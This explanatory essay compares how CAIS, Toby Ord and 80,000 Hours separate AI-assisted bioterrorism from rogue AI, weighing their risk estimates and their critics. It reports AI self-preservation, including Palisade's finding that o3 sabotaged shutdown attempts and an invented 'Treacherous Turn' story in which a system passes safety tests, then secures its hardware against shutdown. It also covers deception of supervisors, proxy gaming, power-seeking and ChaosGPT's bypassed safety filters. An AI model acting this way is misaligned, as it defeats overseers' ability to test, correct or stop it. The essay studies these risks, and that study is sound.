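# How the Center for AI Safety, Toby Ord and 80,000 Hours separate AI-assisted bioterrorism from rogue AI

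## The basic terms, and how the Center for AI Safety sorts risks by cause

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Toby Ord is a philosopher at the University of Oxford whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates how likely various catastrophes are to ruin humanity's future. 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate length of a working life, is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Ord and 80,000 Hours both draw on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

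Misuse, or malicious use, means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals against human interests and that people cannot steer or stop. An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people or machines have deliberately altered or built.

CAIS sorts such risks by their cause, Ord by the hazard that does the damage, and 80,000 Hours by the work that would reduce them. Suppose a cult builds a virus with help from a chatbot and starts a pandemic. Sorted by cause, this is misuse of AI. Sorted by hazard, it is an engineered pandemic, and the label doesn't mention AI. Sorted by work, it may belong to the people who prevent pandemics, to the people who restrict access to AI models, or to both.

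### Four categories and four causes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a long paper for general readers by three CAIS researchers, divides the risks into four categories. Malicious use covers people who intentionally use AI to cause devastation. The AI race is the competition that drives companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control to them, even though nobody wants the result. Organizational risks are accidents that arise because both the systems and the organisations that build them are complex. The rogue AIs category covers the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers. The paper also classifies the categories by cause, which is intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks and internal for rogue AIs.

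They credit the causes to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and cite the 2016 workshop version of his paper. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight pathways, according to when the danger enters (before or after deployment) and what causes it. The cause is either external (somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, or the system's surroundings) or internal. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, used this scheme as the starting point for its own taxonomy of causes, on the grounds that it was widely cited, simple, comprehensive and well defined.

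Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the timing and kept the four causes, but they changed a good deal of what goes under them.

| Category in the CAIS paper | Cause | Nearest cause in Yampolskiy | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | On purpose | AI that people build, hack or order to do harm |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Environment | AI from an unknown source; a cosmic ray that flips a bit |
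| Organizational risks | Accidental | By mistake | Bugs, poor design, misaligned goals |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Independently | A system that modifies itself |

The second row hardly matches, since commercial rivalry has little in common with a stray cosmic ray. The last two rows matter more here because the two schemes classify a badly specified goal differently. Yampolskiy used "internal cause" to mean changes that originate in the system itself, and he put an AI whose designers gave it a goal at odds with human values under "by mistake". Hendrycks and colleagues put much the same machine among the rogue AIs, which they treat as an internal cause. They argue that many dangerous technologies carry risks from malicious people, competition and accidents, but that the risk of a technology pursuing goals against its makers' interests is unique to AI.

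Yampolskiy conceded that most problems would fit several of his categories, and he listed each problem where he thought it most likely to occur. He considered deliberate malice the worst case, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault as well.

### The argument about bioterrorism

Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people in a 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could provide them to the next such group.

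They estimate that 30,000 people now have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens, whereas a few decades ago only a handful of leading scientists could synthesise a new virus. They also note that the price of gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, has halved about every 15 months. AI assistants could raise the number of people by orders of magnitude by helping those who lack the training. AI could also speed up the design of pathogens that are deadlier or more contagious than natural ones. The attacker has the advantage over the defender, because a disease that grows exponentially can cross the world before anyone mounts an effective response. Omicron, a variant of COVID-19, took only 100 days from its detection to infect a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans.

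The evidence about AI that Hendrycks and colleagues had in 2023 is now out of date. Their most striking case was a 2022 experiment in which researchers made a drug-design system favour toxic molecules and got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours, though chemicals do not spread from person to person. For biology, they pointed to early chatbots that could pull together expert knowledge of known pathogens. Models have since done far better on tests of knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that some systems without bioweapons safeguards already outperform experts on numerous virology benchmarks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. But benchmarks don't measure how much a model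 helps the person using it, which is the subject of the 2023 argument. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), hands-on laboratory studies of such people were rare before 2026, and were either short or had ten participants or fewer. The phrase "orders of magnitude" was therefore a conjecture when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it.

The figure of 30,000 needs correcting because the CAIS paper blurs the difference between copying a known virus and creating a new one, which is harder. The figure comes from *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was counting people with doctorates who could follow the simplest existing protocols for assembling a virus from a known genome. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years, at least three times as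 many scientists in neighbouring fields also work with viruses, and the United States trains about a third of such people worldwide. That gives 10,000 Americans and 30,000 people in all.

Esvelt also thought that misuse on a pandemic scale could not yet happen, because nobody had credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. Once somebody published one, thousands of people could make it immediately. On his account, a single discovery would sharply increase the danger even if the number of skilled people stayed the same.

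This bears on the chapter's claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is proportional to the number of people able to make the pathogen. The yearly chance is roughly *N* × *i* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people able to make it, *i* is the share of them who try in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt sets off an epidemic. Ten times as many people means ten times the risk only if *i* and *s* stay the same. So the claim holds only if lack of skill is what limits the risk and newcomers are as likely to want a massacre as the experts were.

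Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, built a model of attacks by lone attackers and very small groups. In the main scenario, AI enables a further 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus and helps attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack then rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent.

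Most of the gap comes from intent. Righetti assumes that 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try in a given year, against 0.03 in a million science graduates, so the people whom AI makes able are on average less likely to try than those who were already able. Righetti doubles the rate for graduates once AI makes the task easier, because people are more likely to attempt something when they have a fair chance of success. Without that doubling, and the one for people without a science degree, the central values give a rise of only four to five times.

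These numbers are guesses with enormous margins; the range for the higher probability is 0.15 to 12.75 percent. Still, six subject experts and five practised forecasters who reviewed the model gave a similar estimate, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Proportionality looks like a fair first approximation that errs on the high side. Intent is the most doubtful input, because there is almost no data on it. In the interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt could name one person in history who would definitely carry out a biological attack if he were active today with the right knowledge, Aum Shinrikyo's virologist Seiichi Endo. The risk also depends heavily on who gets the help. The average American mass shooter has no particular expertise, and it is unclear whether he could use a bioweapon even with AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* treats this doubt as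 central.

Every quantity in that calculation is a count of people or a fact about what they want and can do. None of these helps estimate the danger from an AI system acting on its own, which is a good reason to treat rogue AI in a separate chapter.

### Four routes to rogue AI

Hendrycks and colleagues describe four ways in which people might lose control of an AI system. One is proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the goal its designers intended. For example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game for points, and it kept circling three targets to collect points, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. Another is goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time. Something that was useful as a means can become an end in itself, as money can for people.

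Power-seeking means gaining resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. The standard example is a coffee-fetching robot described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so even this simple task gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Deception means behaving well only while supervised, or only until the system is strong enough to ignore its supervisors. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its engine software to cut emissions only under test conditions.

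Proxy gaming and goal drift could give a system a goal that nobody wanted, and power-seeking and deception could then keep people from correcting it. The Center for AI Safety describes this whole chapter as more speculative than the ones before it, and its discussion of goal drift as the most speculative part.

People also help cause these cases. In the boat race, for example, somebody chose points as the target. "Internal" is therefore an imprecise word for the cause, and Yampolskiy's "by mistake" would often be better. These cases differ from bioterrorism because the people involved did not want the harm.

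### Two stories, and who forms the intention

The paper illustrates its categories with short invented stories, two of which show the division most clearly. In "Bioterrorism", a start-up shares an AI model for biological design with approved researchers, and the full model leaks within weeks. An extremist group has been trying for years to make a virus that would kill large numbers of people, but has failed for lack of expertise. It uses the leaked model to make one, which spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions.

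In "Treacherous Turn", a company trains a system to plan and carry out long tasks. It runs many safety tests and trains the system further whenever it fails one. The system learns to pass the tests but keeps a goal of self-preservation that it had already acquired. After the company releases the system, users find it helpful and supervise it less and less, until shutting it down would be very expensive. The system then secures some of its hardware against shutdown and pursues a goal that harms people.

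The extremists formed their plan before the model existed and would still have it if every copy were deleted; the model contributes skill. In the other story, nobody at the company forms a harmful plan, and deleting the system would leave no one with its goal. The paper in effect separates the two risks by where the harmful intention starts. Neither story mixes them. The AI in the first does what its users ask, and the AI in the second has no biological weapon, although the paper mentions elsewhere that a rogue AI could threaten people with one.

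Even so, the attack in "Bioterrorism" has more than one cause. It would not have happened without the leak, which is an organizational failure. The Center for AI Safety still lists the story under malicious use, because it classifies a risk by human intention even when an accident also contributes.

### Why ChaosGPT counts as malicious use

The same rule explains the Center for AI Safety's seemingly odd placement of ChaosGPT. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into this autonomous agent, with instructions to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". ChaosGPT gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread, and it achieved none of its goals.

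A capable successor would be a rogue AI by the paper's definition, since it would pursue goals against human interests and nobody could stop it. The paper itself describes malicious actors who "intentionally create rogue AIs". But this passage appears in the chapter on malicious use, next to bioterrorism, because a person meant to set the agent loose. Yampolskiy had made the same choice in his grid, which puts hackers or campaigners for machine rights who help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory under "on purpose", even though the AI was already unsafe.

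There are two difficulties with this. The first is that the word "malicious" doesn't fit everyone in the category. Among the people who might release an AI, Hendrycks and colleagues list some who want to cause harm, but also accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible without restrictions, and people who have grown fond of chatbots and believe they deserve freedom. People in the last group mean well, so the category really covers deliberate acts, whatever the motive.

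In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call the four kinds of cause "proximate causes". A proximate cause is ordinarily the one nearest to the harm. If an agent like ChaosGPT killed people a year after its release, by a method its creator had never thought of, the nearest cause would be the agent's own conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues instead classify risks by the first human intention in the chain. They don't do this consistently, since the section on power-seeking, in the chapter on rogue AIs, describes a bad actor who gives agents ambitious goals and too little supervision.

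The placement makes some sense for policy. If the trouble starts with a person, one can try to keep dangerous models away from that person, and the same measures can also be used against a bioterrorist. They don't help when a careful company's system turns out to have the wrong goal.

### What CAIS's later work kept

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), which grew out of this work, keeps the four categories almost word for word. Its wording is milder in one place, where it refers to systems that may outperform humans in many tasks instead of the paper's agents "far more intelligent than humans". The Center for AI Safety's short web edition of the paper has the same four headings and still lists ChaosGPT under malicious use.

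Dan Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper focuses on national security and sorts threats largely by who poses them: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that have escaped human control. (Its "rogue actors" are terrorist groups and small pariah states, not AI systems.) It still separates bioterrorism, which it puts under terrorism, from loss of control, which has its own section. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

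ChaosGPT, however, now appears under loss of control, in a passage on "unleashed AI agents", which says that a single person releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause the disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that loss of control can come about structurally, as society hands over more and more decisions; intentionally, when somebody unleashes an AI to do harm; or by accident, when AI systems that automate AI research improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Three of the four causes from 2023 are now ways of reaching a single outcome, and the fourth, the internal one, is missing from the list. The 2023 paper classes a person who deliberately releases a dangerous agent as a malicious user, but two years later the same act is classed as loss of control, regardless of the person's intention.

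## Toby Ord's separate estimates for engineered pandemics and unaligned AI

Toby Ord sorts risks by hazard, so he doesn't have to settle who intended the harm. In *The Precipice* he estimates how likely each hazard is to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. His estimates come from a table in the book, and the last column below applies his remark that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

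| Hazard | Ord's estimate | In percent | Range, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 to 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 | 1.1 to 10 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 | 3.3 | 1.1 to 10 |
| Other human causes | 1 in 50 | 2 | 0.7 to 6 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
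| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | 17 | |

Ord uses "unaligned AI" to mean AI whose goals do not match human values. His "other human causes" category covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology and some stranger possibilities, such as microbes from other planets. He also lists asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, which add almost nothing to the total risk.

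The rows add up to 19 percent, a little more than 1 in 6, because adding them counts a century with two catastrophes twice. If the hazards are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8 percent, or about 1 in 6.

People often misquote Ord's total of 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction. A May 2026 speech on the Australian Treasury (2026) website does this, but Ord's figure also includes collapse and dystopia. This broader definition affects the comparison between AI and pandemics. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but permanently ended human control would count toward his AI estimate, while a pandemic would count only if it killed people on an enormous scale.

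### Where the numbers come from

The figures are Ord's personal best guesses. He warns readers not to take them as objective or precise, and says they draw on more than he could fit into the book. They assume that humanity will recognize these dangers and do a good deal to reduce them. If humanity carried on as usual, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high.

The estimate for natural pandemics has the best evidence behind it. Humanity and similar species have survived so long that the extinction risk from natural causes is very unlikely to exceed 0.1 percent per century. Ord therefore thinks most of the remaining danger from natural pandemics is that civilization collapses and never recovers. There is no comparable survival record for engineered pandemics, which he rates more than 300 times as dangerous.

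His case for that figure covers accidents, states and terrorists. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories often enough that he considers even the highest level of containment inadequate for research on anything that could cause a global pandemic. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons. Ord knows of no attempt to build a pathogen that threatened all of humanity, but thinks deterrence could lead a state to try. Biotechnology is also getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people could misuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues later made the same argument about AI assistants. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has a tiny staff and no effective way to check that its members comply.

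*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from Ord's book in Nautilus, gives much of his argument about AI. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because they have greater mental abilities. An AI that surpassed people in almost every domain could end that control. One leading approach at the time trained systems to collect as much reward as possible. But human values are too complex to write as a reward formula, and researchers cannot yet infer them fully from behaviour. A very capable system with a slightly wrong formula would have reason to seek power and deceive people, much as in CAIS's account of rogue AI.

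Ord relies on a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers to show that this worry is not fringe. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Half of them put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more. The date is shaky, though. Ord mentions in a note that another group in the survey, asked about occupations instead of tasks, put the 50 percent point at 2138.

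Ord starts from a chance of about one in two that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within the century. His estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI therefore implies a chance of roughly one in five that the arrival of such agents ends in existential catastrophe (1/10 = 1/2 × 1/5). The one in five is a judgement about how hard it will be to align them, and doesn't come from any survey or record.

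### How firm the ranking is

The ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap between 3.3 and 10 percent. If the AI estimate is three times too high and the pandemic estimate is three times too low, engineered pandemics are the greater risk.

Ord doesn't say how probable errors of that size are, but the chance that they reverse his ranking can be roughly calculated. If a factor of three is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the two errors are independent, then the difference between the errors has a standard deviation √2 times as large. The estimates are a factor of three apart, so the chance that engineered pandemics are the larger risk is Φ(−1/√2), or about 24 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

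Ord's margin of error may also be too narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird praises the book but is surprised that Ord allows "only a factor of 3". One of Aird's readers explained that the figure may come from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which leaves an error of at most √10, or about 3.2. Being within a factor of three is therefore nearly the same as having the right order of magnitude. But Aird doubts that anybody knows even the order of magnitude for risks like these. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the chance that Ord ranked the two risks in the wrong order rises to 37 percent.

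The two rows may also count the same catastrophe twice. For example, 1 percentage point of risk might come from a rogue AI that uses a pathogen and be counted in both rows. This figure is illustrative and not Ord's. Subtracting the duplicate point would make the chance of either kind of catastrophe 3.3 + 10 − 1 = 12.3 percent, compared with 13.3 percent from simple addition (ignoring any other overlap).

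The effect is small on the total but can be large on a single row. Counting that one percentage point only under AI lowers the estimate for engineered pandemics from 3.3 to 2.3 percent, nearly a third, while counting it only under pandemics lowers the AI estimate from 10 to 9 percent. A donor who used the table to divide money between biosecurity and AI safety would want to know where the point belongs.

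### What "unaligned AI" includes

To correct for an overlap, one has to know what each row contains. Aird's main complaint is that Ord never says exactly what he means by unaligned AI, and that the table has no other row for AI. He distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe:

- The system isn't trying to do what its operators want, and may seize power for its own ends.
- It is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
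- It does what its operators want, and they are malicious or hungry for power.
- It follows the values people think they have, and these turn out to be the wrong ones.
- It has no goals of its own, but its ordinary use makes the world more dangerous, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord writes mostly about an AI that seizes control. But he says some developers may build systems to win wars or maximise profits. Later in the chapter he mentions "other threats", including a slow handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful ones.

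Aird sees three ways to read the 1 in 10 estimate. It could cover all five kinds, it could cover only some because the rest are negligible, or it could cover only some while the rest are serious but have no estimate. In the third case, the total risk from AI is above 1 in 10. Aird finds it hard to believe that Ord considers the rest negligible, since the table includes a hazard with odds of one in a billion.

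The phrase "other threats" suggests that the estimate excludes deliberate misuse. Ord may count some misuse elsewhere in the table, since a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would fit under dystopian scenarios, but he doesn't say so.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he published in 2024, Ord discusses chatbots that help "bad actors" create pathogens under the heading of pandemics. He says they don't change the risk qualitatively, because biotechnology was already spreading to less skilled people and AI only speeds that up. This fairly clearly places a cult that uses a chatbot to make a pathogen under his pandemic estimate rather than his estimate for unaligned AI. CAIS's scheme also separates such a case from rogue AI.

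The two schemes differ in how they treat people who misuse AI without a pathogen. CAIS puts a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus in the same category as a general who uses it to seize a country. Ord's table includes the terrorist's contribution in the risk from engineered pandemics but has no obvious place for the general.

### Criticism of the estimates

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines each of the book's arguments about biological risk. He argues that Ord lists facts that sceptical experts also accept, then gives a number that doesn't follow from them. Laboratories have accidents, but a repeat of the 1918 influenza would not destroy humanity's potential. A thousand-page report on risky pathogen research, commissioned by the American government, modelled at most 80 million deaths. Ord describes the size of the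 Soviet programme but not how far it fell short of producing a weapon that could decide a battle.

Thorstad is also unconvinced by the example of Aum Shinrikyo. He denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, as Ord and Hendrycks et al. claim it did. He also doubts that such a group could ever do so, and says a motive is no evidence that it could. He objects to the estimate for natural pandemics too, arguing that nobody would expect an existential catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times.

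One reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. The reader also pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and there can't yet be any empirical evidence about it. This is a fair answer to the charge that experts see no present danger. But Thorstad is right that the argument from cheaper biotechnology to a figure of 1 in 30 is still missing steps.

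Another critic tried to supply the steps for both risks, with a probability for each step, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many longtermists write. The essay lists five steps for engineered pandemics. A pathogen able to cause extinction must be possible (1 percent), people must become able to make it this century (10 percent), somebody must make and release it (20 percent), and both public health measures (10 percent) and medicine (10 percent) must fail. Multiplying these gives 2 in a million, less than 1/10,000 of Ord's figure. The essay lists four steps for AI. AI must surpass humans (50 percent), gain the power to take over (10 percent), have a reason to (10 percent), and either wipe people out or keep control permanently (10 percent). Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, which is 1/200 of Ord's figure.

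The essay gives some good reasons for the low numbers. If the minimum viable population is about 7,000, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to cause extinction. The spread of biotechnology also helps people who develop vaccines and treatments. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, whom Ord cites as people who gained vast power through words, took over existing institutions and were not the greatest minds of their time.

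But the biological calculation covers only extinction, while Ord's estimate also includes permanent collapse. Multiplying a long chain of guessed probabilities also tends to produce a small number. A commenter who accepted the four steps for AI put in different values and got 1.2 percent. The commenter then merged the steps about power and motive, on the assumption that many AI systems might take over together, and got 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8 percent, which is close to Ord's 10 percent.

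A more recent objection is that when a list like this ranks many uncertain estimates, the top ones are likely to be there partly because they are too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A blogger's simulation from June 2026 creates 100 imaginary threats, most of them tiny, and adds errors that are typically a factor of 100 in either direction. The top-ranked threat is then overestimated by a factor of about 50,000. In a version that mixes better-understood threats with more speculative ones, the worst speculative threat typically looks 175 times as dangerous as the worst well-understood one, even though it is less dangerous. For comparison, Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

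The direction of this effect is hard to dispute, and if the AI estimate is more uncertain than the pandemic one, that is a reason to lower it more. The size of the effect is harder to establish because it depends on how the true risks are distributed, which nobody can check, and on how wrong the estimates are. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of ten shrinks the exaggeration about a hundredfold, and Ord claims his estimates are within a factor of about three.

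### Ord's later statements

In *The Precipice Revisited*, about five years after finishing *The Precipice*, Ord repeated his original estimates and said that none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but described the picture as mixed for both pandemics and AI.

COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten. Ord was also hopeful about better ventilation and about genetic sequencing that could detect an unknown pathogen early.

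On AI, he noted that the scenario in his book assumed agents trained to pursue a reward. Language models are not inherently agents, and they are trained on a lot of text about human values, so the challenge now is to ensure they are guided by those values. He thought people would probably turn them into powerful agents anyway, which developers have since done. He also said that competition between the largest technology companies had made the situation worse, while growing attention from governments had improved it.

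In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means systems that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. He favours a moratorium on building superintelligence.

That date doesn't fit well with the reasoning behind the 1 in 10. In 2020 Ord started from an even chance that AI would surpass humans at almost everything within a century. If he now sees an even chance by 2038, he must think the chance by 2120 is considerably higher. If it were 90 percent, for example, and the danger on arrival were still one in five, the risk would be 18 percent. The comparison is loose because the two definitions of advanced AI differ. But to keep the estimate at 1 in 10, Ord would have to think such systems are less dangerous than he thought in 2020.

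### Two other ways to divide the risk

The essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) divides AI risk by whether people remain in control. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual job as well as a professional, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, it estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at 5.7 percent with loss of control and 6.0 percent without it.

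The essay bases its overall chance of an AI catastrophe on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 38 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if one did. Multiplying these gives 17 percent. Dividing by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26 percent, on the assumption that no such AI catastrophe happens unless AGI arrives by then. The essay then divides this figure among 16 scenarios and estimates, for each, how often people lose control and how often civilisation can recover. By these estimates, catastrophes without loss of control are nearly twice as common, but a larger share of them are recoverable, so the two existential risks are almost equal. They come to 5.7 and 6.0 percent, a difference that isn't meaningful because the estimates rest on so many guesses.

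The essay's way of classifying catastrophes is more useful than its estimates. It counts a pandemic that someone starts with the help of an obedient AGI as an AI catastrophe without loss of control, whereas Ord would count it under pandemics. Unlike Ord's table, the essay also has a rule for mixed cases. If a misaligned, power-seeking AI helps cause a nuclear war, for example, the essay counts the whole event as loss of control. This prevents double counting, but it makes loss of control look larger relative to the other contributing causes.

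William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, separates engineered pandemics from AI takeover by their long-run effect on civilisation. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) discusses engineered pathogens in the chapter on extinction, and AI takeover mainly in the chapter on value lock-in, the danger that one set of values will prevail worldwide indefinitely. He argues that a pandemic that killed everyone could leave the Earth without any civilisation, whereas an AI takeover would leave one run by machines according to their own goals.

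## How 80,000 Hours spreads the risk over separate problem profiles

80,000 Hours divides risks for a more practical purpose. Its "problem profiles" are articles that each explain one global problem and how readers could help solve it through their work. It picks problems that are large, neglected and solvable, because one more person can usually make the most difference there. It also tells readers to consider which jobs suit them, since good personal fit can outweigh a problem's ranking.

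Given this purpose, it makes sense to split risks by the kind of work needed to reduce them. An engineer who can make cheap respirators can help in a pandemic no matter who started it, but may have little to offer a team that studies why AI systems deceive their testers, so a single profile on both problems would need two sets of advice.

80,000 Hours sometimes combines risks in one profile. In 2025 it moved nuclear weapons into its profile on war between great powers, because nuclear weapons play such a large part in the worst war scenarios. How it divides problems also affects how neglected each one looks. Engineered pandemics get $1–2 billion of funding a year, by its estimate, while fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI. Keeping AI models from helping people build pathogens is a small speciality within either field, and it looks more neglected on its own than as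 part of biosecurity.

### From one article to several

80,000 Hours first published its pandemics profile in April 2020. AI had ranked at the top of its list since 2016, and in August 2022 it published its longest article yet on the subject, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022). The article covered both accidental risks and those people create deliberately. Its main concern was AI that seeks power against human wishes, but a reader's *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* shows that it also dealt with totalitarian regimes and with AI that helps people create dangerous technologies. Hilton put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years at around 10 percent. Ord's figure for unaligned AI is the same, though Hilton's estimate covers more than unaligned AI.

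80,000 Hours split its coverage of AI risk into separate profiles in 2025. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation's old profile mostly concerned AI with goals at odds with human interests, and that "more issues have come into view" since. In June, 80,000 Hours added a profile on people who use AI to seize power and published one on catastrophic misuse. A new profile on power-seeking AI followed in July. Qureshi's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025) presents it as the replacement for Hilton's article, which was not entirely about power-seeking.

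The Center for AI Safety's category of malicious use is split across at least two 80,000 Hours profiles. A terrorist who uses AI to make a virus belongs under misuse. A general who uses AI to take over a country belongs under what 80,000 Hours now calls extreme power concentration, and has no obvious place in Ord's table.

The power-seeking profile is narrower than Hilton's article. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, make five claims:

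1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and to disempower humanity.
3. They could succeed, and this would be an existential catastrophe.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards, despite the danger.
5. Work on the problem is neglected and can make progress.

The first four claims describe a danger. The fifth is included because the article gives career advice, and working on a terrible risk would be a poor choice of job if nobody could reduce it.

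Hilton's article argued mostly from theory, whereas Fenwick and Qureshi also draw on experiments. For example, the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when explicitly instructed to allow them. Fenwick and Qureshi call such evidence suggestive but far from definitive. They also report that reviewers of an earlier study of power-seeking AI gave estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 that ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

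Fenwick and Qureshi wrote in the profile that AI systems still lacked the three traits that would together make them dangerous: long-term goals with the ability to carry out complex plans, a strong understanding of their own situation, and highly advanced capabilities. That statement is out of date. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires a good deal of planning. This doesn't show whether any of them has goals that outlast its current task.

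### The list in 2026

In early November 2026, the menu on the 80,000 Hours website listed loss of control and engineered pandemics as two of seven "core problems". The other five were extreme power concentration, war between great powers, climate change, global health and factory farming. Catastrophic AI misuse was one of six "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours describes as issues that are more speculative at present but could become critical as AI develops. Others included the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space.

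80,000 Hours adopted the name "Loss of control" recently. Its menu still listed "Power-seeking AI systems" in mid-June but had changed by late July, and its topic index still used the old name in November. The new name describes an outcome instead of a behaviour, so it could cover more than the five claims do. For instance, people could lose control by handing over one decision after another, without any AI seeking power. But 80,000 Hours lists that possibility separately, as gradual disempowerment.

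80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong in at least some ways. Since April 2025 it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI. Engineered pandemics remain near the top of the list partly because bioweapons might interact with the risks from AI. Its AI careers page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, lists engineered pandemics among the risks of AI, along with loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

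### Where AI-assisted bioweapons belong

AI-related biological risk appears in all three profiles.

| Profile | Rank in 2026 | How biology comes in | Examples of recommended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Core problem | AI systems might develop bioweapons | Alignment research, monitoring, shutdown methods |
| Engineered pandemics | Core problem | AI makes pathogens easier to build | Early detection, protective equipment, screening of DNA orders |
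| Catastrophic AI misuse | Emerging priority | People use AI to create weapons | Legal liability, licensing, access controls, screening of DNA orders |

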